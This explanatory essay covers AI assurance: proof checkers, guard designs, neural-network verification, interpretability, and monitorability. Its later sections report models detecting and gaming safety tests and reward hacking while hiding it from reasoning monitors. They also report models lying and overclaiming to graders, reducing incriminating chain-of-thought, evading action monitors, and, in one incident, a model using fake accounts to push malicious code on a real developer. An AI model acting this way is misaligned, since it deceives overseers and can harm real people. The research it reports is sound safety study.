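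The checker can also be wrong. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that passed both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent checker. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), by Lean's chief architect, de Moura, explains that it exploited two unrelated bugs, one in each program. Machine Logic objected that no independent checker was known to have caught an error that a main kernel missed. There is now some evidence to the contrary. When Lean's developers and an OpenAI researcher used a security-focused AI to look for more kernel bugs, nanoda caught every bug they found.

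A bug outside the kernel can mislead people too. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, describes an error in how Lean handles text that made a short, nonsensical proof appear on screen as checked. The error affected Lean versions up to 4.33.1, the version Sutherland used to compile the Riemann proof. The communities ran their checkers on an exported copy, out of reach of any malicious code in the original files, so the certification did not depend on what appeared on screen.

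Lean's developers now also supply checkers that come with their own proofs. de Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) describes con-leche, which Claude wrote under Breitner's close supervision. Claude also wrote a proof that, if ordinary set theory is consistent, con-leche accepts only consistent mathematics, and Lean's official kernel checked that proof. The compiler or other software that runs con-leche could still have bugs, so the developers added a translation of it into another programming language. Engineers here verify the internals of the checker rather than those of the model, which is far larger.

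That leaves the axioms, the statements a proof may assume without proving. Someone could cheat by adding the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and then "proving" it in one line. Rubinstein therefore listed every axiom the theorem depends on and found only Lean's three standard ones. One lets a proof choose an element from any non-empty collection, and the other two concern when things count as equal. Hales cites a 1997 result that mathematicians can translate set theory into a logic like Lean's, and a version of that logic back into set theory with added assumptions about very large infinities. A reader who trusts ordinary mathematics therefore has little more to accept.

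The certificate covers only the theorem. It isn't evidence that Claude's next answer will be right, or even that the proof files are safe to run. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at the Fermat code, he put it in an isolated environment before trying to compile it, because AI-written code could in theory delete his files.

### Building around an untrusted model

Few subjects have a checker as general as Lean, but simulators and analysis tools can test plans, schedules and software in a similar way. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) apply this principle to the design of whole systems. They consider aligning opaque models intractable and conclude that "we should stop trying to align AI models". Instead, they want engineers to treat the model as an untrusted black box, check its behaviour from outside while it runs, and ensure that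 no single failure can cause an accident.

Their longer report gives the example of an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays within a certain block of airspace. A neural network flies the aircraft, a conventional navigation system checks its position, and a conventional guidance system takes over if the aircraft is about to leave that airspace. Engineers can verify the navigation and guidance systems in the usual way. The aircraft then stays inside the airspace whatever the network does.

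Outside testing is still useful in such a design. Emergency interventions are disruptive, so the operator wants to know that the network rarely triggers them. These interventions are visible and frequent enough to measure, so a few thousand simulated test flights may be enough to support that claim. Bloomfield and Rushby compare this design with nuclear power stations, where the ordinary control systems need only modest assurance because a separate shutdown system, assured to a much higher standard, keeps the plant safe.

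The guard needs verification as well as testing if the AI might look for weaknesses in it, because a guard with a rare fault gives little protection against a model that can find the fault. Lean's kernel had an excellent record against unintentional mistakes, but an AI-assisted search produced a false proof that the kernel accepted. However, Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit Lean's bugs without being explicitly asked to.

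The proposal becomes harder to apply as systems rely more on AI. A self-driving car's guard may follow sound rules about stopping distances, but if it uses the same neural network as the driving system to detect pedestrians, both will miss any pedestrian the network misses. Engineers can give the guard a different network, but they cannot show that the two will fail independently. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this and call for research into AI checkers that are demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor.

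Many office tasks have no definite standard to check outputs against. An automated check on a model that rewrites text cannot distinguish a non-native speaker polishing a letter from a student disguising a copied essay. Human review may not solve this, because people who supervise automation tend to either ignore it or trust it completely. Tests of accuracy also miss outputs that are dangerous because they are correct, such as accurate instructions for making a weapon.

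Nobody has specified a safe boundary for everything an agent might do on a computer while it handles a company's correspondence or does research. Blocks can stop particular actions, such as payments above a certain amount, but safety still depends on the model's own behaviour for all other actions.

In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) also want safety cases to cover the whole system and its setting. Unlike Bloomfield and Rushby, they keep a separate argument about the general-purpose model, based on evaluations, audits and attempts to provoke bad behaviour. Keeping that argument seems better when the guards are incomplete. One of their examples is an AI system that recommends treatment for sepsis. A hospital could add a simple rule that stops it recommending a drug that raises blood pressure for a patient whose pressure is already high, but no such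 rule covers everything a general-purpose model might tell a doctor.

Bloomfield and Rushby also advise policymakers to put near-term harms ahead of threats to human existence, partly because they thought in October 2025 that current technology was "a long way" from real intelligence. Thirteen months later, Claude and Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis. A model that can do this may still lack many human abilities, but the forecast now looks much less secure. Their order of priorities depends partly on that forecast, though their engineering proposal doesn't. Their complaint that regulators rely on "trivial tests" for the gravest threats matters more if those threats are closer.

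More capable AI also makes good guards easier to build. Con-leche was part of Lean's standard distribution by mid-October 2026, eleven weeks after Breitner started on an earlier design with Claude. Breitner could specify exactly what con-leche had to guarantee, which nobody can yet do for an agent that runs a company's correspondence.

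## What would it take to verify a neural network from the bottom up?

Con-leche has one job, so its developers needed only one main specification. For larger systems, engineers use compositional verification: they prove that each part meets its own specification, then combine the proofs into a theorem about the whole system. This works for ordinary hardware and software, but it fails at the first step with a large neural network, because nobody knows what the parts are.

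### A lightbulb with a proof

Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues verified a small controller that operates a lightbulb over the Internet (*Integration Verification Across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System*, 2021). They wrote its application, device drivers, compiler and processor in Coq, a proof assistant similar to Lean. *The Verified IoT Lightbulb* (Chlipala, Erbsen and colleagues, 2020) describes how the project began with a commercial microcontroller and ordinary C code. The team then replaced the hardware and the software separately, showing that each new piece worked with its conventional counterpart.

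In outline, the final theorem joins three claims:

1. The processor does only what the definition of its machine language allows.
2. The compiled code, run according to that definition, does only what the source program allows.
3. The source program does only what the lightbulb's specification allows.

The processor, running the compiled code, therefore does only what the lightbulb's specification allows. Because the proof is modular, a developer who improves the compiler has to prove only the second of the three claims again.

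*Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope*, a blog post by one of the lightbulb's authors, explains why a mistake in the middle of this chain usually isn't fatal, even though the definitions there can be as long as a book. Suppose a program reads the 101st element of a list of 100. The application's author may assume that this returns a harmless default value, while the compiler's author assumes that no correct program ever does it, and so lets the compiler delete safety checks. If the two verify their work separately, both proofs can succeed even though the product fails. If they have to prove everything as a unit, the mismatch makes one of the proofs fail. People who rely on the final theorem therefore have to trust only the specification at the top, the description of the hardware at the bottom, and the proof checker.

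Verifying software from the bottom up used to take a great deal of skilled labour. According to *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025), most earlier attempts to verify device drivers required highly manual theorem proving, and some required people to write and analyse the drivers in assembly language. AI has since taken over much of the proof writing. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified xv6, a small teaching operating system, with the help of Claude agents. Its kernel has 6,657 lines of code and the proof has about 1.6 million, or roughly 240 lines of proof per line of code. The project took 102 days, including building the framework, and uncovered 11 bugs in xv6.

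A computer checked the proof, so the two researchers did not have to read it. They still had to design the overall plan and work closely on the specifications, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. At the bottom of the chain, the proof assumes that the official description of the processor is correct, and the researchers found a bug in that description.

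Even a theorem this large proves only a narrow set of properties. If a user types a command to print "hello world", it guarantees that the system can print only those words or one of the listed error messages. The theorem would still hold if the machine printed nothing, and it doesn't rule out one program leaking data to another.

### Coverage, the everyday version

Most safety-critical software has no such proof. Aircraft software developers generally follow DO-178C, an industry standard that regulators accept. They derive tests from the written requirements and then measure structural coverage, the share of the code's structure that those tests exercised. The standard is stricter when a failure could do more harm. For software whose failure could be catastrophic, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

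Suppose reverse thrust is available only if the aircraft is on the ground and the pilot has pulled the lever. Three tests are enough for this rule: one with both conditions true, one with only the first true, and one with only the second true. A rule that joins ten conditions with "and" needs 11 tests, whereas trying every combination would take 1,024.

Full coverage doesn't prove that the code is correct, since a line can work in the test and fail with other values. Coverage is mainly useful for exposing gaps. If the tests for all the requirements leave a line unexecuted, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the line has no reason to be there. Engineers can investigate which, because somebody wrote the line for a purpose.

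### What a neural network lacks

The code that runs a neural network is short and repetitive, and engineers could verify it in the usual way, for example by proving that it multiplies and adds the right numbers in the right order. But almost everything that distinguishes a safe model from a dangerous one is in the weights, and both run on the same code. A single prompt may run nearly every line of that code, so a tester could reach close to 100 per cent line coverage while learning almost nothing about whether the model is safe.

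Testers can instead count how many of a network's neurons respond during the tests. This resembles a coverage measure but lacks what made coverage useful, because no requirement explains what each neuron is for. A neuron that never responds could be harmless or part of a mechanism that operates only in rare circumstances.

Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, identifies this lack of coverage criteria as a fundamental obstacle to testing AI. Engineers often test other complex systems on the hardest cases, assuming that a system that handles those will handle easier ones. Sifakis points to simulations where this assumption fails for AI drivers, which may get through a complex junction but fail at a simpler one with fewer vehicles.

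The paper also separates two kinds of property that people want from an AI system. Behavioural properties, such as never hitting a pedestrian, depend only on inputs and outputs. Cognitive properties, such as honesty, depend on what the system knows and how it decides. If an agent asserts that the Earth is flat, an observer cannot tell from the statement whether the agent is lying or mistaken. Sifakis writes the condition for dishonesty as

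says(*x*, *p*) ∧ knows(*x*, ¬*p*),

which means that agent *x* asserts *p* while knowing that *p* is false. Anyone can check the left half by reading the output. The right half requires access to the agent's knowledge, and a language model has no list of known facts to look up. Researchers can train a probe to guess from the activations whether the model treats a statement as true, but then they have to show that the probe measures knowledge rather than something that happens to accompany it.

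"Has no hidden goal" is even harder to formalize. A formal version would have to define, in terms of weights and activations, what it means for a model to have a goal and what it means to conceal one. No accepted definition of either exists, so even an AI agent that could write a million lines of proof would have no theorem to prove.

One way around this is to replace the cognitive property with a behavioural one, such as "the agent never copies its weights to an outside server". Engineers can define that precisely for a given computer system. But when an act is this easy to define, blocking it with a network rule is much simpler than proving that the model will never do it.

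Sifakis would prefer to build agents with their goals, rules and knowledge in an explicit store that others can inspect. This would give the formula something to refer to. But if a neural network still turned camera images or text into entries, the difficulty would remain, because an inspector could read the entries without knowing how the network had produced them.

### Proofs about small networks

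Researchers have proved properties of small neural networks for years. Sifakis argues that people can validate a network's properties only by testing, so they can refute a claim about its behaviour but never prove it. This is too strong as a general statement, but it describes frontier models well enough.

The standard example is a set of 45 networks for an experimental aircraft collision-avoidance system called ACAS Xu. Each has 300 neurons and takes in five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. In 2017 a program called Reluplex proved statements about them such as "if the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn", with exact ranges for "near" and "from the left". The proof covers every combination of inputs in those ranges, including untested ones.

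The method relies on each neuron having only two states: it outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Once a solver fixes the state of every neuron, the network reduces to linear equations, which are easy to check. But 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Solvers rule out enormous groups of combinations at once, though in the worst case the work still grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

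There is no single limit on the size of network that can be verified, because the difficulty depends on the property as well as the network. Later tools have handled image classifiers with millions of weights, but they usually prove only that tiny changes to one particular picture will not change its label. Such a proof does not apply to other pictures. *Verification of the learned model*, guidance from the Centre for Assuring Autonomy, allows developers to use either testing or static analysis as evidence, but warns that learned models can be hard to analyse.

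These networks differ from a language model in more than size. The ACAS Xu proofs were possible because each input is a physical quantity, so an engineer can define a dangerous region with a few inequalities. Nobody can define "requests that would help someone build a weapon" that way, or write a formula that identifies the harmful answers.

### Finding parts in a trained model

Interpretability researchers try to recover the missing parts after training. Individual neurons make poor candidates, because the same neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder looks for better ones. It is a second, smaller-purpose network that takes the activations at one point in the model, turns them into a much longer list of numbers called features, and then tries to rebuild the original activations from that list. Training minimises

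‖*h* − *D*(*z*)‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁,

where *h* is the activations, *z* is the list of features and *D* is the step that rebuilds the activations. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilding. The second penalises large feature values, which pushes most features to zero on any given input. If the model combines many concepts but uses only a few at a time, each feature may end up matching one concept. Researchers, or more often another language model, then look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and give it a label, such as "Texas".

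A list of concepts does not explain how the model gets from one to the next, so researchers use a transcoder, which learns to reproduce one of the model's processing steps instead of copying its activations. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature found in one layer can contribute directly to the output of every later layer. Researchers replace the original neurons with these features to build a replacement model whose steps people can follow.

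In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in 2024, using 30 million features. One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They traced which features influenced the answer, "Austin", and drew the influences as a graph. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". A weaker path went directly from Dallas to "Austin".

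The graph describes the replacement model, so the team checked the graph against Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened too, and Claude named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with ones for California, Claude answered "Sacramento". Interventions like these provide much better evidence than a plausible label, because the researchers predicted the effect before they saw it.

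### How much of a model this explains

The method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts that Lindsey and colleagues tried, and they estimated that even those successes captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Part of the reason is that the graphs don't explain the model's attention, the process that moves information between words, which is sometimes where the important computation happens. On a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph showed that the model picked the option it had internally marked as correct, but not how it identified 1945 as the correct answer.

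*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods up to mid-2026, collects other measures of what is missing. When researchers replaced all the original neurons in an 18-layer model with the transcoder, the most likely next word matched the original model's on only about half of the prompts. They can make the match exact for a single prompt, but only by holding the attention fixed and correcting each layer for whatever the features failed to capture, and nobody can interpret those corrections.

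The features also depend on chance. If researchers train two sparse autoencoders on the same model and data but from different random starting points, often fewer than half of the features appear in both. Features for common, clear concepts tend to reappear, while those for rare concepts vary. Bottom-up verification needs a specification for each part, and this instability means that researchers do not yet have a settled list of parts to specify.

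An incomplete explanation of a model can still support some claims. To show that the model works out an intermediate step on the Dallas prompt, researchers only need to find that step and intervene on it. But an incomplete explanation can't show that a model has no mechanism for deceiving its users, because the mechanism could be in the part that nobody has explained. Gaps in the explanation matter most for proving that a capability is absent, which Barez and colleagues count among the main reasons to look inside a model, since tests can only confirm that a capability is present.

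### Models with fewer than 1,500 parameters

Some researchers have tried to find out how large a model people can explain completely. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, published *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, each trained on a simple task. ARC focused most on a family of networks that read a list of numbers and report the position of the second largest.

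The smallest of the three networks that ARC describes in detail has ten parameters and only has to find the smaller of two numbers. Its decision depends on the sign of *a*₀*x*₀ − *a*₁*x*₁, where *x*₀ and *x*₁ are the inputs and the coefficients *a*₀ and *a*₁ take different values in six wedge-shaped regions. In four of the regions, the larger coefficient is always on the side that gives the right answer. In the other two, the answer is reliable only if the coefficients are almost equal, and they agree to about one part in 2,048. From this, ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000 without running the network on any examples, and the measured rate was very close.

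To decide whether an explanation is complete, ARC counts, in bits, the coincidences that the explanation leaves unexplained or that have to be checked. Checking that a weight is positive adds one bit, for example, because the weight could as easily have been negative. The explanation of the ten-parameter network comes to about 40 bits. ARC calls this a full understanding because training plausibly required about that many bits of selection to produce the network. An explanation that needs far more bits than training did is closer to a list of observations.

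Checking a network region by region soon becomes impractical because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps in the calculation. For a 32-parameter network that takes lists of three numbers, ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to shorten the work, and believes it more or less understands the result.

The next network has 432 parameters, finds the second largest of ten numbers and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. One neuron keeps a running maximum of the numbers so far, leaving out the latest. Others hold the maximum with one particular number left out, which helps to locate the second largest. The researchers used this idea to build a network by hand that is right 99 per cent of the time. But they had worked out only 5 of the trained network's 16 neurons, most of the other 11 were more densely connected, and the small approximations in the analysis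 added up. They could not derive the 95.3 per cent from the weights nearly as efficiently as they could measure it by running the network on random lists.

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly 90 billion times as many as the largest network that ARC more or less understood. The comparison exaggerates the problem in one way, because many safety claims need much less than a full account of a model's accuracy. For example, the proof about xv6 covers what the kernel may do, but not how fast. Still, ARC's researchers could not finish explaining the third of their tiny networks despite substantial effort, even though they knew its task and the correct answer for every input and had no reason to expect it to hide anything.

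### The first question and the hundredth

Most of the computing for circuit tracing happens before researchers analyze any prompts. Barez and colleagues estimate that training the cross-layer transcoders for Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with about 9 billion parameters, takes roughly 3,844 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. At an illustrative $2.50 per chip-hour, that costs about $9,600. Researchers can then use the same transcoders for any number of prompts.

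This fixed cost rises steeply with the size of the model. For a model with *L* layers, *d* activations per layer and *e* features for each activation, the transcoders need

*ed*²(*L*² + 3*L*)/2

parameters. The *L*² arises because every layer's features connect to all the later layers. With 40 layers, 4,000 activations and 32 features for each activation, the formula gives about 440 billion parameters, to explain a model that would itself have around 8 billion. Doubling both the depth and the width multiplies the size of the transcoders by almost 16 but that of the model by only about 8. Using fewer features saves money and leaves more of the model unexplained.

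People's time is the main cost of each later question. In 2025 Anthropic said that it took a few hours of human effort to understand the circuits behind a prompt of only tens of words. If that means three hours at $100 an hour, the expert time for 32 prompts would cost $9,600, as much as the computing. If only a quarter of prompts yield a satisfying explanation and the failures take as long, each success takes 12 hours and costs $1,200. AI agents may reduce this cost sharply, as they did for the proof of xv6. But a computer could check that proof without anyone reading it, and no equivalent checker exists for the claim that a graph has captured the important part of a model's reasoning.

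Some questions take much less work to answer. Once researchers have found a feature or trained a probe for a particular concept, a computer can check it on every prompt with little extra computation. Most of the work is in establishing what the feature or probe actually detects.

After a network is retrained, researchers have to repeat some or all of the initial work of interpreting it. When a programmer edits one function in a verified kernel, the modular proof shows which other parts depend on it, and the rest of the proof still holds. Further training can change almost every weight in a network at once, and there are no module boundaries to limit the effects. At the least, researchers have to check whether the old transcoders still reproduce the new model's activations and repeat the interventions that supported their explanations. If the old transcoders match poorly, researchers have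 to train new ones, and because features are unstable, many of the old labels may have no counterpart in the new set.

Researchers can reduce the work by training one network, called a crosscoder, on the activations of both versions of the model to help show which features they share and which have changed. But this requires another training run and has the same gaps as the other methods. Developers can't safely skip it just because the new version passes the old tests, since, as Barez and colleagues point out, the mechanism behind a behaviour can change while the measured behaviour stays the same.

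## Do a frontier model's outputs show what it has decided?

An evaluator who cannot explain a network part by part has to judge it by its outputs. That is enough for a proof or an invoice total, because the evaluator only needs to know whether the output is correct. Judging a claim about how a model will behave next month is harder, because the evaluator has to infer something about the process that produced today's outputs. The inference goes wrong if the model's text misdescribes that process, or if the process runs differently in tests and in use. Here, a model has "decided" something when its activations already determine what it will do, whether or not its text mentions the decision.

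Researchers study the gap between a model's outputs and what it has decided by observing models that nobody has asked to hide anything, instructing models to hide something, and training models to conceal. Only observing uninstructed models can show how often the gap occurs in practice. Experiments with instructed models show that they can conceal, and experiments with trained models show that a certain kind of training can lead to concealment.

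### Suspecting a test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before release, published new results on monitorability in December 2026. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what the system is doing and whether it is working as intended. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) concludes that many of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated.

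One problem is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. A pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of the runs in one test, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's results. An alignment evaluation checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend, rather than how capable it is. Google's Gemini 4 Argon even wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. In June 2026, *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had risen within a few months from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, noted in its reasoning that its scenario was probably fictional.

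All of these record a suspicion that may or may not have affected what the model did next. The 96 per cent figure also doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 can tell tests from real work. If it suspected a test just as often during real work, its suspicion would not indicate whether it was being tested, and would not make its test results any less applicable to real use.

A little algebra separates these issues. Let *s*ₜ be the share of test runs in which a model suspects a test, and *s*ᵤ the share of real uses in which it does. Let *f*₁ be its failure rate when it suspects a test and *f*₀ its failure rate when it doesn't, and assume that each of these rates is the same in tests and in use. Then

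failure rate in use − failure rate in tests = (*s*ₜ − *s*ᵤ)(*f*₀ − *f*₁).

The tests can mislead only if the model suspects a test at different rates in tests and in use, and the suspicion changes its behaviour. The institute's figure is an estimate of *s*ₜ. An evaluator needs the other three numbers before drawing any conclusion about safety.

Counting written remarks also misses any suspicion that a model never writes down. Anthropic looked for unwritten suspicion in the model's internals. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews transcripts from an automated audit, and a judge model scores each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readouts connect an awareness of being tested to a concrete choice. For Mythos 5.2, 43 per cent of transcripts scored 6 or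 more, compared with 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

By that definition, the awareness did affect behaviour in the 43 per cent. But cheema reasonably objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. A model might turn down a shortcut because it suspects a test, or take a risk because it thinks no real person can get hurt. Both would score 6 or more, but they have opposite implications for how the model would behave in use.

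### When the suspicion changes what a model does

OpenAI reported in December 2026 that its newer models can often tell when someone is testing them and may then give the answers evaluators expect, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), which summarises an article in The Decoder. The company therefore combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and internal use, and automated auditing agents that look for misbehaviour.

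A study that OpenAI had published a month earlier complicates the picture. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in comparable situations in real use. The tasks were long, and in each one the agent met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and had to choose how to respond. All six models did worse in the tests, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they had been on their best behaviour there.

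To find out why, the researchers varied what they told the agents. Telling them that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them what the evaluation measured made a large difference. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the success rate in opposite directions. The models with the largest gaps between tests and real use also most often wrote down a wrong guess about the test's purpose.

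Suppose an agent clearing old files from a server finds a notice saying that one folder is off limits. It may look for a way around the notice if it thinks it is being tested for persistence, but it will probably stop if it thinks the test is for caution. Awareness of the test can therefore make a model look less safe than it is, and an evaluator who knows only that the model noticed the test can't predict which way the error goes. Comparing the model's behavior in tests and in real use depends on how well the situations match, since evaluators design tests to be tempting and ordinary work often isn't.

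A small experiment on Anthropic's models found the more worrying effect, in which a model behaves better when told that its behaviour is being measured. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, used a honeypot, an environment with a planted shortcut, and added one line to the start of the prompt: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs without the line and 7 per cent with it. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate barely changed, from 57 to 53 per cent.

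This result can be reconciled with Hsu and Arnesen's finding that announcing an evaluation changed little, because peralice's line also reveals what the benchmark measures. In both studies, information about the objective changed behaviour. The experiment by peralice, who calls the results very tentative, covered a single environment and took a couple of days.

The next table applies the formula to these numbers. It combines the 96 per cent for Mythos 5.2 with the shortcut rates for Fable 5.2, a different model, so it illustrates the size of the problem and isn't an estimate for either model.

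| Share of real uses in which the model suspects a test | Shortcut rate in tests | Shortcut rate in use |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 8.1% | 8.1% |
| 50% | 8.1% | 20.5% |
| 10% | 8.1% | 31.3% |

An evaluator would see the same 8.1 per cent in all three cases, however many times they ran the test.

Other results from peralice suggest that the problem is real for Fable 5.2. On a benchmark of honeypots, the model's cheating rate was close to zero in almost every environment and averaged about 10 per cent, against about 30 per cent for Opus 5.5, the next best. The graders were right to mark some of the remaining runs as cheating, though peralice at first suspected a grading error. In those runs, the model had claimed that its solutions used slightly different numbers from those in its code. It also exploited a weakness in a programming benchmark that wasn't built as a trap. Overall, peralice thought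 that Fable 5.2 did better than Opus 5.5 in recognisable honeypots, but lied, overclaimed and exploited weak graders about as much.

### Mistaking real people for part of the test

A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat something real as a test. In July 2026 AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a standard security exercise that required it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes one case in which it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

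To examine whether the model believed these people were real, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the situation as a simulation and studied what the model wrote. It often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers.

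A question-and-answer test of Mythos 5 would have recorded the reassuring statement, and only a test of its actions could have exposed the attack. The model's written reasoning also doesn't show whether it carelessly formed a belief and acted on it, or settled on the attack first and then produced a justification. The practical response for an evaluator is the same in either case. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence of an alignment failure, even if the model wrote that nothing was real. Excusing every such case would have meant excusing the one that had actual victims.

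Newer models behaved better in this kind of test. XenoSpectrum reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this is because of better training or because the models were aware of being tested. Either would produce the same good results, but only better training would give much confidence about how the models behave in real use.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Chain of thought falls between black-box and white-box evidence, because it is text that the model returns but is supposed to describe the process that led to the answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, AISI and elsewhere, argued that systems that "think" in human language give overseers a chance to spot an intention to misbehave, but that this chance might be fragile and some misbehaviour would go unnoticed.

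The way a standard language model computes gives a reason to expect its text to be informative. Activations pass through a fixed number of layers for each piece of text the model produces. Later positions can use the activations of earlier ones, but information only moves upwards through the layers, so a chain of unwritten steps can't be longer than the number of layers. Writing down an intermediate result removes this limit, because the written result becomes input to the bottom layer. To solve a problem that needs many steps in sequence, the model therefore has to write down at least some of them.

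*Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors that read a model's chain of thought did better than those that saw only its actions, and that longer chains were typically easier to monitor. Frontier models were generally, though not perfectly, monitorable. These results are less reassuring the more a model can work out before it has to write anything.

AISI had models answer mathematics problems without written working, and measured each problem's difficulty by estimating how long a strong competition student would need to solve it. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, whereas the best earlier model had managed only problems that would take about 6.

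If a model's written reasoning for a short task contained no sign of a bad motive, an evaluator used to be able to argue that the model could hardly have worked out anything elaborate without writing it down. The test result makes that argument much weaker for Astra. It still doesn't show that Astra can plan 40 minutes' worth of deception without writing it down, because models train heavily on competition mathematics, and a plan that depends on how other people respond may need a different kind of working.

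OpenAI's researchers have looked into where the ability comes from. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, links it to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a network learns to predict text. The usual measure of success at this stage is perplexity,

exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁)),

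where *N* is the number of pieces of text, or tokens, and *p* is the probability that the model gave to each token *x*ᵢ after seeing those before it. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Wang and colleagues found that models with lower perplexity reason better without written working, as do models with certain changes to their architecture.

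This is awkward for developers because the purpose of pretraining is to lower perplexity. They can avoid a training method that degrades written reasoning, but they can hardly avoid making their models better at prediction. The study treats the ability to reason silently as an imperfect proxy for monitorability, and a model that can reason silently may still write out all its reasoning. Even so, OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more intelligent.

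### Controlling what the reasoning shows

A model that writes out its reasoning may still be able to choose what to include. To measure this, AISI told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, according to 凤凰网, but they still struggled when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. The finding applies only to models that had explicit instructions, and AISI gave no figure for how often anything similar happens in ordinary use.

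Wang and colleagues found that this kind of control can increase with training on text that other models wrote and with reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards for its results. This control can also go unnoticed for a long time. In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (October 2026), Cheng pointed out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control over its reasoning than any current model, and that nobody had known because the relevant benchmark didn't exist when the model came out.

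OpenAI found that its agents, without being told to conceal anything, sometimes wrote noticeably less reasoning after learning that a monitor was watching. According to The Stack, a technology news site, OpenAI's documentation for Astra reports that the chain of thought now contains less incriminating information, and that the reasoning is shorter and often omits or weakens the evidence a monitor needs. An earlier OpenAI study had called models' reasoning generally interpretable and easy to monitor. Tomek Korbak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, wrote that the company's safety strategy has no good substitute for monitoring models' reasoning. AISI also found that recent models more often get past a monitor that sees only their actions.

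Developers can cause the problem by accident if they train on the reasoning itself. Cheng quotes a small experiment from Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, which concerned reward hacking, or earning credit by exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored. In a training run where the scoring had access to the model's thoughts, signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26 per cent in relative terms, while words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the text. The share of reward hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent by the end. In a comparable run where the scoring had no access to the thoughts, mentions stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the training pressure on the thoughts caused the drop in mentions.

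The run wasn't part of any production model, and the damage isn't always so large. OpenAI once accidentally graded the reasoning of some of its models during training, and concluded after an investigation that the effects were probably not substantial. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* says that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80 per cent of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused. So an evaluator who wants to use written reasoning as evidence should ask how the developer trained the model, which is outside-the-box information.

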